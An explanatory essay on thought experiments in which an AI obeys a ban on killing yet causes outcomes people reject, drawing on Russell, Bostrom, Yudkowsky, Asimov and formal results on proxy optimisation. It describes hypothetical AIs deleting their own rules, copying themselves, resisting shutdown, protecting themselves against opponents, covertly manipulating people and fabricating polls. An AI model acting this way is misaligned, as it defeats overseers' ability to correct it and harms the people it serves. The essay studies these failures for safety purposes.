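# Thought experiments about an AI that is told not to kill anyone and still does something people would hate

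## What are these thought experiments, and what do they assume?

In one family of thought experiments about AI safety, people give a powerful AI a worthwhile goal and forbid it to kill anyone. The AI obeys the prohibition and reaches the goal, but leaves the world in a state that almost everyone would reject. It does what its instructions require, without malfunction or ill will, so the problem must lie in the instructions or in the choice to build a machine that follows instructions in this way.

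### Russell's climate example

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, described one such case on BBC Radio 4 in October 2019. Wells recounts the interview in *Could asking A.I. the wrong question lead to humanity’s downfall?*. Russell imagined a very intelligent future climate control system with the job of returning carbon dioxide to its preindustrial concentration. The system works out that "the easiest way is to get rid of all the human beings". If it were forbidden to kill people, Russell said, according to Wells, it might instead suggest to people, or convince them, that they should have fewer children, and the population would still eventually reach zero.

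Wells paraphrases this second half, and Russell's New York Times essay of the same month, which The Lowdown Blog reposted, stops at the lethal plan. The details of the non-lethal plan are therefore loose, including whether the machine suggests smaller families or convinces people to have them. The difference matters because people can turn down a suggestion, and the story becomes alarming only if the persuasion works on nearly everybody.

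The example has four steps, which recur throughout the family:

1. Someone gives the system a goal that sounds good. Here it is preindustrial levels of carbon dioxide.
2. The easiest route to the goal turns out to be lethal. People cause the emissions, so a world without people has none of theirs.
3. Someone sees this coming and forbids killing.
4. The system moves to a plan that kills nobody, still reaches the goal, and produces another outcome people do not want.

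Russell stated the goal without a deadline, which supports the fourth step. If births stopped tomorrow, the last people would die of old age in roughly a century. A human planner would consider that a very slow climate policy, but a system with no deadline loses nothing by waiting.

Other thought experiments start from a different goal, such as human happiness, and go through the same steps. Iyad Rahwan, a computer scientist who heads the Center for Humans and Machines in Berlin, described one of the milder cases to Prospect, a commercial one in which a machine instructed to sell more IVF treatment might encourage people to put off having children so that more of them need it later.

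### Objectives, constraints and specifications

An *objective* is what a system is set to achieve, often expressed as a score to make as high as possible. In the climate case, the score could measure how close the atmosphere is to its preindustrial state. A *constraint*, such as "no one is killed", is a condition that every acceptable plan must meet, however well the plan scores. The *specification* is the full statement of what the system should do, made up of the objective and the constraints. An *optimiser* is a system that searches possible plans for the one that scores best on its objective.

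Let *P* be the set of plans open to the system, *S*(*p*) the score of a plan *p*, and *K* the set of plans in which somebody is killed. Without the ban, the optimiser picks the plan in *P* with the highest *S*(*p*). The ban restricts that choice to plans outside *K* but does not change *S*. If *S* measures only carbon dioxide, adding the ban does not give it a term for whether anybody is still alive.

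A *specification failure* is a bad result that satisfies the specification as written, because the specification left out or misdescribed something people care about. *Singapore Consensus 2026*, an expert statement of research priorities from July 2026, separates verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that the specification meets the needs of the user, the developer or society. The climate system would pass verification, because an inspector would find the right amount of carbon dioxide in the air and no killings. It would still fail validation, and checking more closely whether the system followed its instructions would not reveal that failure.

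According to *Singapore Consensus 2026*, subtle errors in a specification can give unacceptable results even with a single user whose preferences are fixed and well defined, if the system optimises rigidly for the literal wording. So although people do disagree about population and climate, that disagreement can't be the whole explanation for the failure.

Calling a result bad also requires something to compare it with. The best possible result is too strict a standard, because people would still be glad of a climate system that restored the atmosphere ten years later than the best possible system. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proposes comparing the outcome with what would have happened had nobody deployed the machine. It calls the value of that course of events the baseline value, and any outcome with a lower value detrimental. A detrimental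 outcome can be minor, such as a robot knocking over a vase, so the paper adds a lower reference point, the "orthogonal value", which is roughly the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with human preferences. The further an outcome drops from the baseline towards this point, the more catastrophic it is.

Marklund and colleagues considered using the worst possible outcome as the lower point but rejected it, because only a malicious machine would aim for that outcome and malice is not their concern. The definition fits Russell's example well. Nearly everyone now living would consider a planet without people worse than one with people and an unsolved climate problem, but the system did not set out to make anything worse.

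### Two other faults

An AI can also do harm because it learned the wrong goal, or because it pursues the right goal badly. Neither is a specification failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows the difference through an experiment with an agent trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards and penalties. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order in a simulated three-dimensional world. During training, an expert bot in the same world always visited them in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow the bot.

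The researchers then swapped the expert for a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed the bot, steering skilfully around obstacles and collecting repeated penalties, even though its inputs included those penalties. The specification was sound, since only the correct order had ever earned a reward. But the agent had learned a different goal, "follow the partner", which matched the intended one as long as the partner was right. In another test, the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, and it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. This was simply a failure of skill, and it lowered the score less. An agent that stands still or wanders at random usually scores 0 or 1, whereas the agent that competently followed the wrong partner scored well below zero.

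*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a simpler case of a wrongly learned goal. An agent in a video game received a reward only for collecting a coin, but it learned to run to the end of the level instead. This behavior achieved the intended goal during training but not afterwards.

A climate system with a wrongly learned goal might try to keep the readings on the instruments low, which it could do by tampering with them. A failure of skill might be miscalculating a chemical spray and poisoning the sea. In Russell's story, the system has exactly the goal its makers wrote down and pursues it without error, so neither problem occurs.

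The distinction matters because the remedies differ. More skill fixes clumsiness, and more varied training can fix a wrongly learned goal. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, agents trained on short games kept hoarding shields after all the monsters were dead, but agents trained on longer games, which included stretches without monsters, did not. Neither remedy fixes a specification failure, since a more skilful climate system with the same instructions would just be more effective at emptying the planet of people.

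In real systems, the two faults are harder to tell apart. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, counts the training data as part of the specification along with the reward, and when a system learns from examples, it can be hard to say whether the examples were wrong or there were just too few of them. A system can also have both faults at once. The thought experiments avoid this difficulty by assuming that the machine has the stated goal and pursues it flawlessly, so whatever goes wrong must come from what people asked for.

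### What the stories take for granted

The bad ending also depends on four assumptions that are rarely explicit in the stories and can each be questioned. The machine searches very widely, has great power, and treats the goal as final, and nobody stops it in time.

**The machine searches very widely.** Few people would list "persuade humanity to stop having children" among the options for climate policy, and the system finds that plan only if it looks far outside the usual measures. A system that chose only among carbon taxes, wind farms and tree planting would never reach it, whatever its score rewarded. Machines do sometimes find solutions nobody gave them. In an interview for Aventine's *The Likelihood and Risks of Superintelligent Machines*, Russell described a self-driving car algorithm that had to handle a four-way stop where no driver could tell what the others intended. It discovered,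 apparently first in simulation, that it could back up a few inches to signal that the other car should go first. But that solution was still about driving, which is a much smaller leap than going from climate measures to population policy.

**It has great power.** The non-lethal plan would take more power than it may seem to, because humanity would survive and could grow again if a few scattered communities went on having children. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make the general point that human populations live far apart and depend on infrastructure to very different degrees, so even a process able to devastate global institutions would need some further mechanism to reach everyone. They also warn against inferring power from intelligence, since a system may excel at mathematics or software and have little influence outside the setting in which people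 use it. Its autonomy, its access to the world, its ability to keep operating and the weakness of the safeguards around it each need a separate argument. Russell's description of the climate system as "very intelligent" doesn't establish any of them.

However, machines may have been reaching goals for years by altering what people want, without much intelligence. In the Aventine interview, Russell argued that social media algorithms set to maximise clicks already work partly by making users more predictable consumers of whatever the algorithm can send them. He offered this as one explanation among several for recent changes in society, so it is suggestive evidence at best. The story also does not strictly need extinction. A machine that talked half of humanity out of having children would need less power and would still appal most people.

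**The climate system treats the goal it was given as final, as if nothing else mattered.** Russell contrasts it with a taxi driver. A passenger who asks for the airport has not stated a complete objective, because if being at the airport were all that mattered, the driver could go 180 miles an hour and mow down pedestrians. The driver fills in the rest from a shared understanding of what people care about. In the New York Times essay, Russell called this way of building machines, in which people "feed objectives into them, and off they go", the standard model of AI, and said it was a mistake. Russell proposes building machines that stay uncertain about what people want, and so regards this assumption as a design choice that engineers could make differently. One may also doubt that a machine that understands people well enough to talk them out of parenthood would read its orders so literally.

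**Nobody stops the machine in time.** In IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, Russell gives his standard reply to the question of why people could not switch the machine off. A superintelligent system would already have thought of that and taken steps to prevent it, because it would fail at its objective if it were off, not because it wished to live. Russell compares switching it off to beating AlphaGo, the champion Go program, just by putting stones on the right squares. The reply is strong if the machine has great power and treats its goal as final. Without those two assumptions it is much weaker, so it does not independently support the assumption that nobody stops the machine in time.

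The thought experiment also concerns a finished superintelligence and leaves out the weaker systems that would come before it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* argues that general capabilities tend not to jump suddenly, and that even on single tasks a leap from chance to above 90 per cent in one round of scaling is very rare. If so, people would probably see milder versions of the problem first. The same paper accepts that AI which automates AI research could produce a great deal of progress quickly, leaving less time to react. Assessments of existing systems go out of date quickly. In February 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that these systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control, and described the likelihood, nature and timing of the future risk as uncertain. Five months later, *Singapore Consensus 2026* still considered current capabilities insufficient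 for loss of control but found growing evidence for every relevant ability, including persuasion and evasion of oversight.

Russell's non-lethal plan puts particular strain on this assumption because it would take decades. Governments count births, so they would have time to notice the fall and ask about its cause. But they would have no attack to respond to, only a very large number of private decisions, and a machine might hide its part in those. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* imagines an AI that helps to plan a city. It persuades the planners to adopt a layout most residents would dislike, fabricates polls supporting it and conceals the complaints, all of which a ban on killing would allow.

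The ending follows easily from the four assumptions together, but it may not follow if any one of them is removed. Yet Russell draws a broad lesson, which he explains in the Aventine interview by comparison with tax law. Governments have been writing tax laws for 6,000 years, by his count, and clever lawyers still find ways around them. In the same way, he argues, adding prohibitions to a machine with the wrong fixed objective is "not going to work". The climate story might prove this engineering claim by showing that any such prohibition must leave a gap, or it might only illustrate a difficulty that has to be established by other means.

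## What happens in the best-known cases?

The ban on killing fails in three ways in the best-known stories. In some, the machine deletes the rule or finds a way around it, and people die. In others, such as Russell's climate example, it keeps the rule and nobody dies, but people hate what it does instead. In several of the oldest stories, the machine must protect people as well as avoid harming them, and its protection ruins their lives. Fixing one of these failures may not fix the others.

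### The machine gets rid of the rule

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, wrote *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) for general readers, loosely adapting *Superintelligence* (2014) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In one of its examples, people order a superintelligent AI to cure cancer. Its objective depends only on how much cancer remains, how quickly the cure works and how likely it is to succeed. Launching the world's nuclear missiles scores better than inventing a medicine on all three, because killing everyone eliminates cancer at once and is more certain to work than a drug nobody has discovered yet.

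Suppose the programmers then add "but make sure not to kill anybody". In Alexander's example, the AI has a 50 per cent chance of curing cancer within five years if it follows the rule and looks for medicines. If it deletes the rule from its own program and then launches the missiles, it has a 100 per cent chance of ending cancer today. It deletes the rule, because its instructions don't forbid this.

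The programmers add a second rule, against deleting rules. The AI installs a copy of itself without the ban on killing on another supercomputer, and the copy launches the missiles. The programmers then forbid such copies and every other way of removing the ban that they can think of. The AI looks for a loophole in the wording, such as releasing a deadly virus on the grounds that the virus does the killing. It works on medicines only if it finds no loophole.

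Alexander also considers giving up on rules and telling the AI to cure cancer in the way its programmer wants. That fails too, because a very persuasive AI may find it quicker to make the programmer want a nuclear war than to develop a drug.

The first rule in this example mentions human life, but the AI's score gives life no weight, so the rule is only an obstacle to a better score. A human doctor doesn't look for ways around the ban on killing patients, because the point of the work is to keep them alive.

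The first escape, deleting the rule and then launching the missiles, works only if the machine checks its actions one at a time. Deleting a line of code kills nobody, so it passes the check, and by the time the machine launches the missiles, the check is gone. A machine that applied the ban to whole plans would reject this one before taking the first step, because the plan kills billions of people. The copy and the virus are harder to exclude, because somebody has to decide whether deaths caused by a second machine or a germ count as killings by the first machine.

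This example is also in some tension with another part of the same text. Alexander reports an argument by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro that a system with almost any goal will try to keep that goal, since it is less likely to reach a goal it no longer has. If so, a machine whose goal included not killing people would protect that part of the goal as strongly as the rest. The cancer AI drops the ban only because the ban is not part of its goal. The example is therefore a stronger argument against adding a ban to a goal that doesn't include it than against every possible ban. Alexander prefers an AI that agrees with human morality and would no more want to cure cancer with missiles than its programmers would, but he admits that nobody knows how to write that morality down.

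### Nobody dies, and people hate the result

In the short story "Failed Utopia #4-2" (2009) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI, the AI never gets rid of its rules. The story follows Stephen Grass, who wakes in a stone cell, many years younger, with a fingertip he had lost in an accident restored. A withered figure, which turns out to be the AI, explains what has happened through a fable.

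A "wise fool" found a young genie, a self-improving AI, and brought it up to grant one wish, that people should be happy. He knew the old tales about badly worded wishes, so he gave it 107 precautions, including never to want to lie, arrange people's lives from outside or tamper with their minds. The genie grew up over about three hours and then began to carry out the wish.

Much of what the AI did sounds attractive. It stopped people ageing, made their injuries heal and put them somewhere warm where food is easy to gather. It also set guards in the air that stop people from killing each other, which goes well beyond a ban on killing by the AI itself.

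But the AI had also worked out that men and women can make each other only somewhat happy, because neither is close enough to what the other desires. A precaution prevented it from altering their minds to close that gap, so it moved all the men to Mars and all the women to a place far away, and created new companions designed to suit each sex better. Stephen's wife and daughter are alive and well, but he will not see them for decades, because the men must first reinvent the technology to travel. The AI expects humanity to be considerably happier in about a week.

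The precaution against tampering with minds works perfectly, but it also leads the AI to separate families. Because the AI could not change people's minds to suit their marriages, it changed their circumstances instead. Its instructions did not account for people wanting a say in what happens to them, or for the many who would keep a promise to a husband or wife even if breaking it made them happier. The instructions also overlooked the companions. The one in Stephen's cell, who insists that she is a conscious person, five minutes old, had no say either.

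When Stephen protests, the AI replies that it can already predict all his arguments. It knows how people would have wanted it programmed, but it "was not programmed to care". The list of things that stop it doesn't include an objection from the person concerned. The fool left this out deliberately, because people are sometimes wrong about what will make them happy. An AI that gave way to every objection could do very little for anybody, but ignoring all of them allowed this one to do what it did.

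One precaution did allow for mass discontent. The AI would die if 90 per cent of humanity asked for its death. When Stephen asks, the AI tells him the figure has reached roughly 89.8 per cent, and moments later it is gone. The rule works as written, but everything the AI built stays in place and the men are still on Mars. If the fool who wrote the rule had required the same 90 per cent to approve a plan beforehand, the separation would never have happened.

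Some of the precautions are weaker than the AI suggests. It says its programming forbids it to leave people thinking they understand AI when they do not. The new companion gives Stephen that false impression instead, and the AI dismisses this because it did not choose for her to speak. That is much the same excuse as blaming the virus. Yudkowsky also never explains how moving half of humanity to another planet fits with the precaution against arranging people's lives from outside.

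The story is fiction, so its author decided what the list of 107 precautions would include and omit. Readers learn of only a handful of them and cannot judge whether a more careful creator would have done better. One early reader commented that the arrangement did not sound so bad, although in the story nine people in ten want the machine dead.

Russell's climate system also leaves everyone alive, but its goal concerns the atmosphere, not people. The AI in Yudkowsky's story does something monstrous even though its only goal is human happiness. A goal about people's welfare is therefore not enough to protect them, because describing welfare as a single quantity leaves out a great deal.

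### Bostrom's perverse instantiations

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls this kind of failure *perverse instantiation*, which means meeting a goal as stated in a way that defeats the purpose of the person who set it. In his best-known example, an AI is told to make people smile. Its programmers might picture it telling funny jokes, as a commentary from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) describes, but the AI instead paralyses everyone's facial muscles into a constant beaming smile.

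A smile is a proxy for happiness, a measurable stand-in that usually accompanies what people want but can occur without it. Bostrom then tries a patch, a prohibition meant to exclude the bad plan just discovered. The new order is to make people smile without directly interfering with their facial muscles. The AI instead stimulates the part of the brain that controls those muscles, which produces the same fixed smile.

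The next attempt asks for happiness itself instead of a proxy. Popular Science's *How To Create Super-Intelligent Machines That Won’t Kill Us* recounts that the AI might then implant electrodes in the pleasure centres of people's brains. Unlike the people with frozen smiles, these people may really feel wonderful, and the objection is that they wanted a life with other things in it. Yudkowsky's fool foresaw this plan and ruled it out with the precaution against tampering with minds, which led the AI to separate the sexes instead.

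These examples don't include a ban on killing, and nobody has to die in them. They belong with the others because they show that the problem isn't specific to death. A rule against touching facial muscles fails in the same way as a rule against killing when the machine has another way to get a high score and its objective gives it no reason to avoid it.

The guide *Superintelligence 12*, written for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, lists perverse instantiation among "malignant" failures, which it defines as failures that involve human extinction. That definition is too narrow for the examples, because paralysing everyone's face would not make humans extinct. The guide also lists a feature that fits better, which is that people do not get a second try. A machine able to paralyse everyone's face could presumably also stop people from undoing it.

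Bostrom distinguishes perverse instantiation from what he calls infrastructure profusion, in which an AI turns most of the world's resources into equipment for pursuing its goal. Infrastructure profusion is harmful because of how many resources the AI uses. In the smile example, the AI might need only a modest amount of equipment, and the harm comes from the result itself.

The idea is much older than computers. *Superintelligence 12* traces it to genies and to King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and found that this included his food. One participant in the group's discussion pointed out that the comparison with genies can mislead. Genies in fiction often twist a wish on purpose to teach the wisher a lesson, whereas the AI in these thought experiments is not trying to trick anybody and damages other things people care about only as a side effect of reaching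 the goal.

Like the AI that confronts Stephen Grass, Bostrom's machine can know what its makers wanted and still act on what they wrote. "The AI may indeed understand that this is not what we meant," Bostrom writes in a passage that a reader quotes in the comments on *varieties of doom*, an essay on the forum LessWrong.

Whether a surprising plan is perverse depends on what the person giving the order wanted. Russell's self-driving car, backing up at the four-way stop, had also found a solution its designers never intended, and they were presumably pleased. People build such systems partly in the hope of finding solutions like that, so a rule against surprising plans would exclude good ones too.

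Another participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 12* proposed an order that seemed to have no perverse reading: make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing anyone, disturbing the world or preventing it from going on as usual. Any horrible plan would disturb the world, so the order excludes it. According to the argument, a machine that can't interpret "going on as usual" correctly probably can't interpret "make ten paperclips" correctly either.

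A rule to keep everything as usual is a good answer for paperclips, provided that somebody can express it in a form the machine will follow. It is harder to apply to the other examples, because a machine that cures cancer, repairs the climate or makes everybody happy must change the world a great deal, and the rule would forbid that. The programmers would be back to their original problem of specifying which changes they want and which they don't.

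### The duty to protect becomes the harm

In an interview for The Next Web's *Artificial Intelligence could kill us all* (2014), Stuart Armstrong, then a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, began by imagining a superintelligent email filter whose job is to remove viruses from incoming messages. The filter could kill everyone and shut down every computer so that nobody would send another virus. Armstrong called this "sort of a silly example" of how many different goals might lead to the same lethal plan.

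The interviewer asked whether programmers could add a rule against killing humans. Armstrong answered that the rule would be harder to write than people first suspected, because someone would have to define "human being", "life" and "death". If the programmers succeeded, he said, the machine's goal would be to entomb everyone in concrete bunkers 10 kilometres underground, on feeding drips, because anything else would give a less ideal outcome.

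The bunker plan makes sense only if the machine treats the rule as an objective and tries to make deaths as rare as possible, whatever their cause. It must then prevent deaths from traffic, murder and bad weather, and a person deep underground on a drip is safe from most of these. A machine that is simply banned from killing can comply by leaving people alone. Later in the interview, Armstrong spoke of a machine misreading the instruction "keep humans safe", which fits his example much better than "don't kill humans" does.

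People in the bunkers would stay alive but could do almost none of the things they normally do. To fix this, Armstrong suggested describing to the machine what a good life for humans is and what it may and may not interfere with.

Isaac Asimov put a duty of this kind into his Three Laws of Robotics, which he first set out in full in the story "Runaround" (1942). The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, "through inaction", to allow one to come to harm. The Second Law requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect its own existence unless that conflicts with either of the first two.

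The First Law's inaction clause requires a robot to step in whenever it sees harm coming to a person. Without the clause, the robot could obey the law by standing still. People can't stop the robot by ordering it to stand back, because the Second Law requires it to obey orders only when they don't conflict with the First.

Asimov explored the reason for the First Law's inaction clause in "Little Lost Robot" (1947). Researchers at a space station sometimes have to work briefly in mild radiation, and their robots keep rushing in to drag them out, wrecking their own delicate brains. To get some work done, the station orders a few robots without the clause. Susan Calvin, the company's robot psychologist, is appalled. She explains that such a robot could drop a heavy weight above a man, knowing that it was quick enough to catch the weight in time. The law would permit this because letting go would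 not injure him. The robot could then decide not to catch the weight and let it kill him.

In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the First Law protects humanity as a whole rather than any one human being. Four enormous computers, the Machines, direct the world economy and have ended war and want. When small errors appear, such as a slight surplus of steel and a canal two months behind schedule, Stephen Byerley, the head of the world government, suspects sabotage by the Society for Humanity, which opposes the Machines. Calvin works out that the Machines are making the errors on purpose. Each error makes an opponent lose a job or some influence. The Machines have reasoned that humanity would suffer without them, so they must protect themselves, and they do so with as little harm to individuals as they can.

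Byerley finds this horrible, while Calvin thinks it may be wonderful. Nobody starves or goes to prison, and the harm to any one person is slight. But people can no longer decide where their society is going, and the Machines will not tell them so because the knowledge might hurt them. A reader could more reasonably side with the machines in this case than in any of the others.

*Superintelligence 12* gives Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947) as an early application of perverse instantiation to AI. In the story, humanoid robots from a distant planet drive Underhill, who sells household robots in a small town, out of business. Their directive is "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". They cook, clean, build and drive better than anyone, and people sign over their property in return for the service.

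The humanoids then begin guarding people. They stop people from driving because it is dangerous, and they fit doors that only a humanoid can open. Underhill's daughter gives up the violin because the humanoids play better than she ever will. People become miserable because they have hardly anything left to do that is both safe and worth doing. The humanoids count misery as a harm too, and they treat it with surgery.

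Underhill's lodger, an old man named Sledge, invented the humanoids after a war destroyed his own world. He wanted machines that would protect people from each other. He tries to destroy the central brain that runs them but fails, and they operate on him. He wakes up cheerful and believes he was ill and imagined it all. Underhill, terrified, tells the humanoid beside him that he is perfectly happy, and sits with his hands folded because nothing is left for him to do.

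When people complain about help, the helper usually takes it as a sign that something has gone wrong and stops. The humanoids instead take complaint as a symptom and treat it with surgery, so they never count it as evidence against their directive. Yudkowsky's AI leaves Stephen Grass able to hate what it has done.

In Roger Williams's novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* (written in 1994 and published online in 2002), a programmer named Lawrence builds a computer, Prime Intellect, that has to obey Asimov's Three Laws. Once the computer discovers how to control matter directly at any distance, it can prevent every death in the world, and the inaction clause requires it to do so. It eventually remakes the universe as a kind of simulation under its control, in which nobody can die and people can have nearly anything they ask for.

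People can have anything except a real death. Caroline was very old and close to dying when Prime Intellect made her young again. She becomes famous for a sport in which people arrange to die in gruesome ways, and Prime Intellect agrees to hold back until the last moment before reviving them. She wants something to be at stake again, but the First Law overrides her wishes. Asimov's robots had the same law, but they could protect only the people within their reach, so it made them fussy colleagues on a space station. Prime Intellect becomes the ruler of everything under that law only because it can do far more.

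The table sets the cases side by side.

| How the ban fails | Case | Instructions | What the machine does | What the instructions miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The machine removes or dodges the rule | Cancer cure in *Superintelligence FAQ* | Cure cancer; kill nobody | Deletes the rule, copies itself without it or finds a loophole, then kills everyone | Any weight for human life in the objective itself |
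| Nobody dies, but people hate the result | Russell's climate system | Restore preindustrial carbon dioxide; kill nobody | Talks people out of having children | The future of humanity |
| | "Failed Utopia #4-2" | Make people happy; follow 107 precautions | Separates men and women for decades | Consent, promises and family ties |
| | Bostrom's smiles | Make people smile; later, leave their facial muscles alone | Paralyses faces, then stimulates the brain | Real happiness and control of one's own body |
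| Protection becomes the harm | Armstrong's bunkers | Filter out email viruses; keep people from dying | Entombs everyone on feeding drips | Everything in a good life except survival |
| | "The Evitable Conflict" | Run the economy; let no harm come to humanity | Quietly ruins its opponents' careers | Self-government |
| | "With Folded Hands" | Serve, obey and guard people from harm | Stops risky activities and operates on the unhappy | Freedom to take risks and to complain |
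| | *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* | Follow Asimov's Three Laws | Makes death impossible | The wish for a life with something at stake |

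## Why can a machine obey the ban and still do harm?

A ban on killing rules out some plans, but the machine still uses the same score to choose among the rest. A small example with invented numbers shows how this works.

### Four plans for the climate

Suppose Russell's climate system can choose among four plans and scores each one only by how much it reduces carbon dioxide. The table shows these reductions as invented figures on an arbitrary scale.

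| Plan | Reduction | People killed |
|---|---|---|
| Kill everyone | 140 | 8 billion |
| Persuade everyone to stay childless | 130 | 0 |
| Keep most people sedated | 120 | 0 |
| Build clean energy | 100 | 0 |

With no ban, the system kills everyone, because that plan has the highest score, 140. A ban on killing removes that plan, so the system persuades everyone to stay childless, which scores 130. The programmers notice and add a patch against talking people out of having children. The system then sedates most of the population, which scores 120 because sedated people don't drive or fly. It builds clean energy only after the programmers add another patch against sedation.

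Three prohibitions are enough here because the table has only four rows. A system that searches widely considers far more plans and picks the highest-scoring one that no prohibition covers. If the programmers overlooked a single horrible plan that scores 101, the system would choose it over clean energy.

The result also depends on the order of the rows. If clean energy scored 135, the ban on killing would be enough, and if it scored 150, the system would need no ban. But there is a general reason to expect harmful plans near the top. A clean energy plan has to reduce carbon dioxide while people go on heating their homes, travelling and having children. A system that can drop those requirements has more plans to choose from, so its best plan scores at least as well. No harmful plan could score higher, though, if clean energy could return the air all the way to its preindustrial state and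 the score measured nothing else.

### A penalty for each death

Programmers can also write the rule as a penalty:

score = reduction − λ × deaths

Here "deaths" means the number of people a plan kills, and λ (lambda) is the number of points the plan loses for each death. The plan that kills everyone now scores 140 − 8,000,000,000λ. The other three plans kill nobody, so they still score 130, 120 and 100, whatever the value of λ.

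A tiny penalty is enough to stop the system from killing everyone. That plan scores lower than the childless one as soon as λ exceeds 10 divided by 8 billion, or about 0.00000000125 points per death. If the programmers raised λ to a million points per death, the first plan would score far lower, but the other three scores wouldn't change. Persuading everyone to stay childless would beat clean energy by 30 points at any value of λ.

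The size of λ does matter for plans that kill some people but not all. At 0.000000002 points per death, killing everyone loses 16 points and drops to 124. But a plan that killed one billion people and achieved a reduction of 135 would lose only 2 points, so it would win with 133. A strict ban rules this plan out, as an infinitely large λ would. The ban is therefore the safer way to prevent killing, but it works no better than the penalty against the plans that kill nobody.

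Counting deaths from every cause makes the problem worse. Under the childless plan, the 8 billion people now alive eventually die, and after that there are no more deaths. Under the clean energy plan, the same people die, and so do their children and grandchildren. Clean energy therefore loses more points, and the higher the programmers set λ, the greater the childless plan's advantage.

For clean energy to rank first, the score needs a term that distinguishes it from each plan ranked above it. A penalty for each person talked out of parenthood would distinguish clean energy from the childless plan, but sedation would still score 120.

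### The general result

The plans came out in this order because the numbers were invented to make them do so. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, reach a similar conclusion from general assumptions. In their model, a human builds a powerful robot to improve the world but can tell it about only some of the things that matter. A list of *L* numbers describes the state of the world, one for each attribute that people care about. They make the following assumptions:

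- People's utility, *U*, measures how good a state is for them. It goes up whenever one attribute goes up and the others stay the same.
- Resources are limited. A cost function, *C*, also goes up with every attribute, and a state is possible only if its cost is zero or less.
- Each attribute has a floor, *b*, below which it cannot fall.
- The robot's objective is a proxy that covers only *J* of the attributes, where *J* is smaller than *L*. The proxy goes up with each attribute it covers and ignores the rest.
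- The robot moves the world from one possible state to another until the proxy is as high as it can get, or keeps raising it forever if it has no maximum.

The utility, cost and proxy functions are all continuous, which means that they have no sudden jumps.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy leaves out is at its lowest possible level. Suppose the proxy leaves out the cleanliness of rivers, and the rivers in the final state could still get dirtier. The robot could let them get slightly dirtier, which would free some resources without lowering its score. It could then use those resources to improve an attribute the proxy does cover, which would raise its score, so the state was not final.

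An attribute at its minimum is not necessarily a disaster, so a further theorem covers how much people lose. It applies when, for every utility level *u*, the states that satisfy the resource limit and have a utility of at least *u* form a compact set. A compact set is closed (it includes its own edges) and bounded (it does not go on forever in any direction). Loosely, if the robot pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or worse than *u*.

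Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition holds if and only if the following is true. For every utility level *u*, every proxy of the kind described and every attribute the proxy omits, optimising the proxy eventually brings utility down to *u* or below if that attribute's floor is low enough. People can therefore lose any amount of utility if the floor is low enough, whichever method the robot uses to optimise.

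Their example is a system that recommends content online. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, and utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100, because users' attention and space in the interface are limited. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers have the system maximise a proxy built from revenue and engagement. If no attribute can fall below zero, the best possible state has all four at 5, for a total utility of 20. The proxy is highest when revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are zero, for a total utility of only about 14.1. As the system optimises, utility rises at first, then levels off and falls. The same happens with any other pair of attributes in the proxy.

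### What a ban on killing changes in the model

The climate system's proxy covers one attribute, the state of the atmosphere. A ban on killing protects a second. If the programmers add the ban to the score as a penalty, *J*, the number of attributes the proxy covers, rises from one to two. If they make it a strict constraint, they raise the minimum value allowed for that attribute so that the system cannot lower it.

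In both versions, the argument about the rivers still applies to everything else. Without killing anyone, the robot can reduce the number of children born, or the hours that people spend awake, and use what it gains to improve the atmosphere. The theorem about losses also still holds. It requires a low floor under just one omitted attribute, and the proof keeps all the other floors fixed, so raising one of those does not help. If people care about a thousand things, a proxy for the atmosphere plus a ban on killing leaves 998 unprotected, and adding a ban on persuading people to stay childless still leaves 997.

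A ban on killing doesn't protect the other things people care about, so the machine can still do harm in stories where nobody dies. Yudkowsky's 107 precautions would have the same weakness, however carefully someone wrote them, if people cared about more things than the precautions covered.

### When the theorem does not apply

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives an example in which people are protected because the things they value cannot fall below zero. They care about happiness, *x*, and beauty, *y*, and their utility is *x* + *y*. Limited resources keep 2^*x* + 2^*y* at or below 20. A machine that optimises only happiness ends with *x* at about 4.25 and no beauty at all. Utility falls from 6 to 4.25 if both values started at 3, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if both started at 2. People in a bad enough situation can therefore gain even from a machine that destroys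 everything its objective leaves out, provided that they had little of it to lose.

Russell's example is open to this objection, because births can't fall below zero. The theorem guarantees unlimited losses only if some lower limit is low enough, and the story doesn't show that any is.

Neth also considers the compactness condition too strict. It excludes every utility function with a worst possible level, but a machine can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. He proposes a different condition, Actual Balance, which holds if some omitted attribute is above its floor today and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's. Together with the result about omitted attributes, this condition implies that people end up worse off than they started if the optimisation runs to its end.

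Actual Balance suits the climate story. People have children now, and most would consider any world in which nobody ever has another child worse than the present one, however clean its air. That is a value judgement that mathematics can't prove, but few readers of the story would dispute it. With Actual Balance, the argument doesn't need to assume that things can get infinitely bad.

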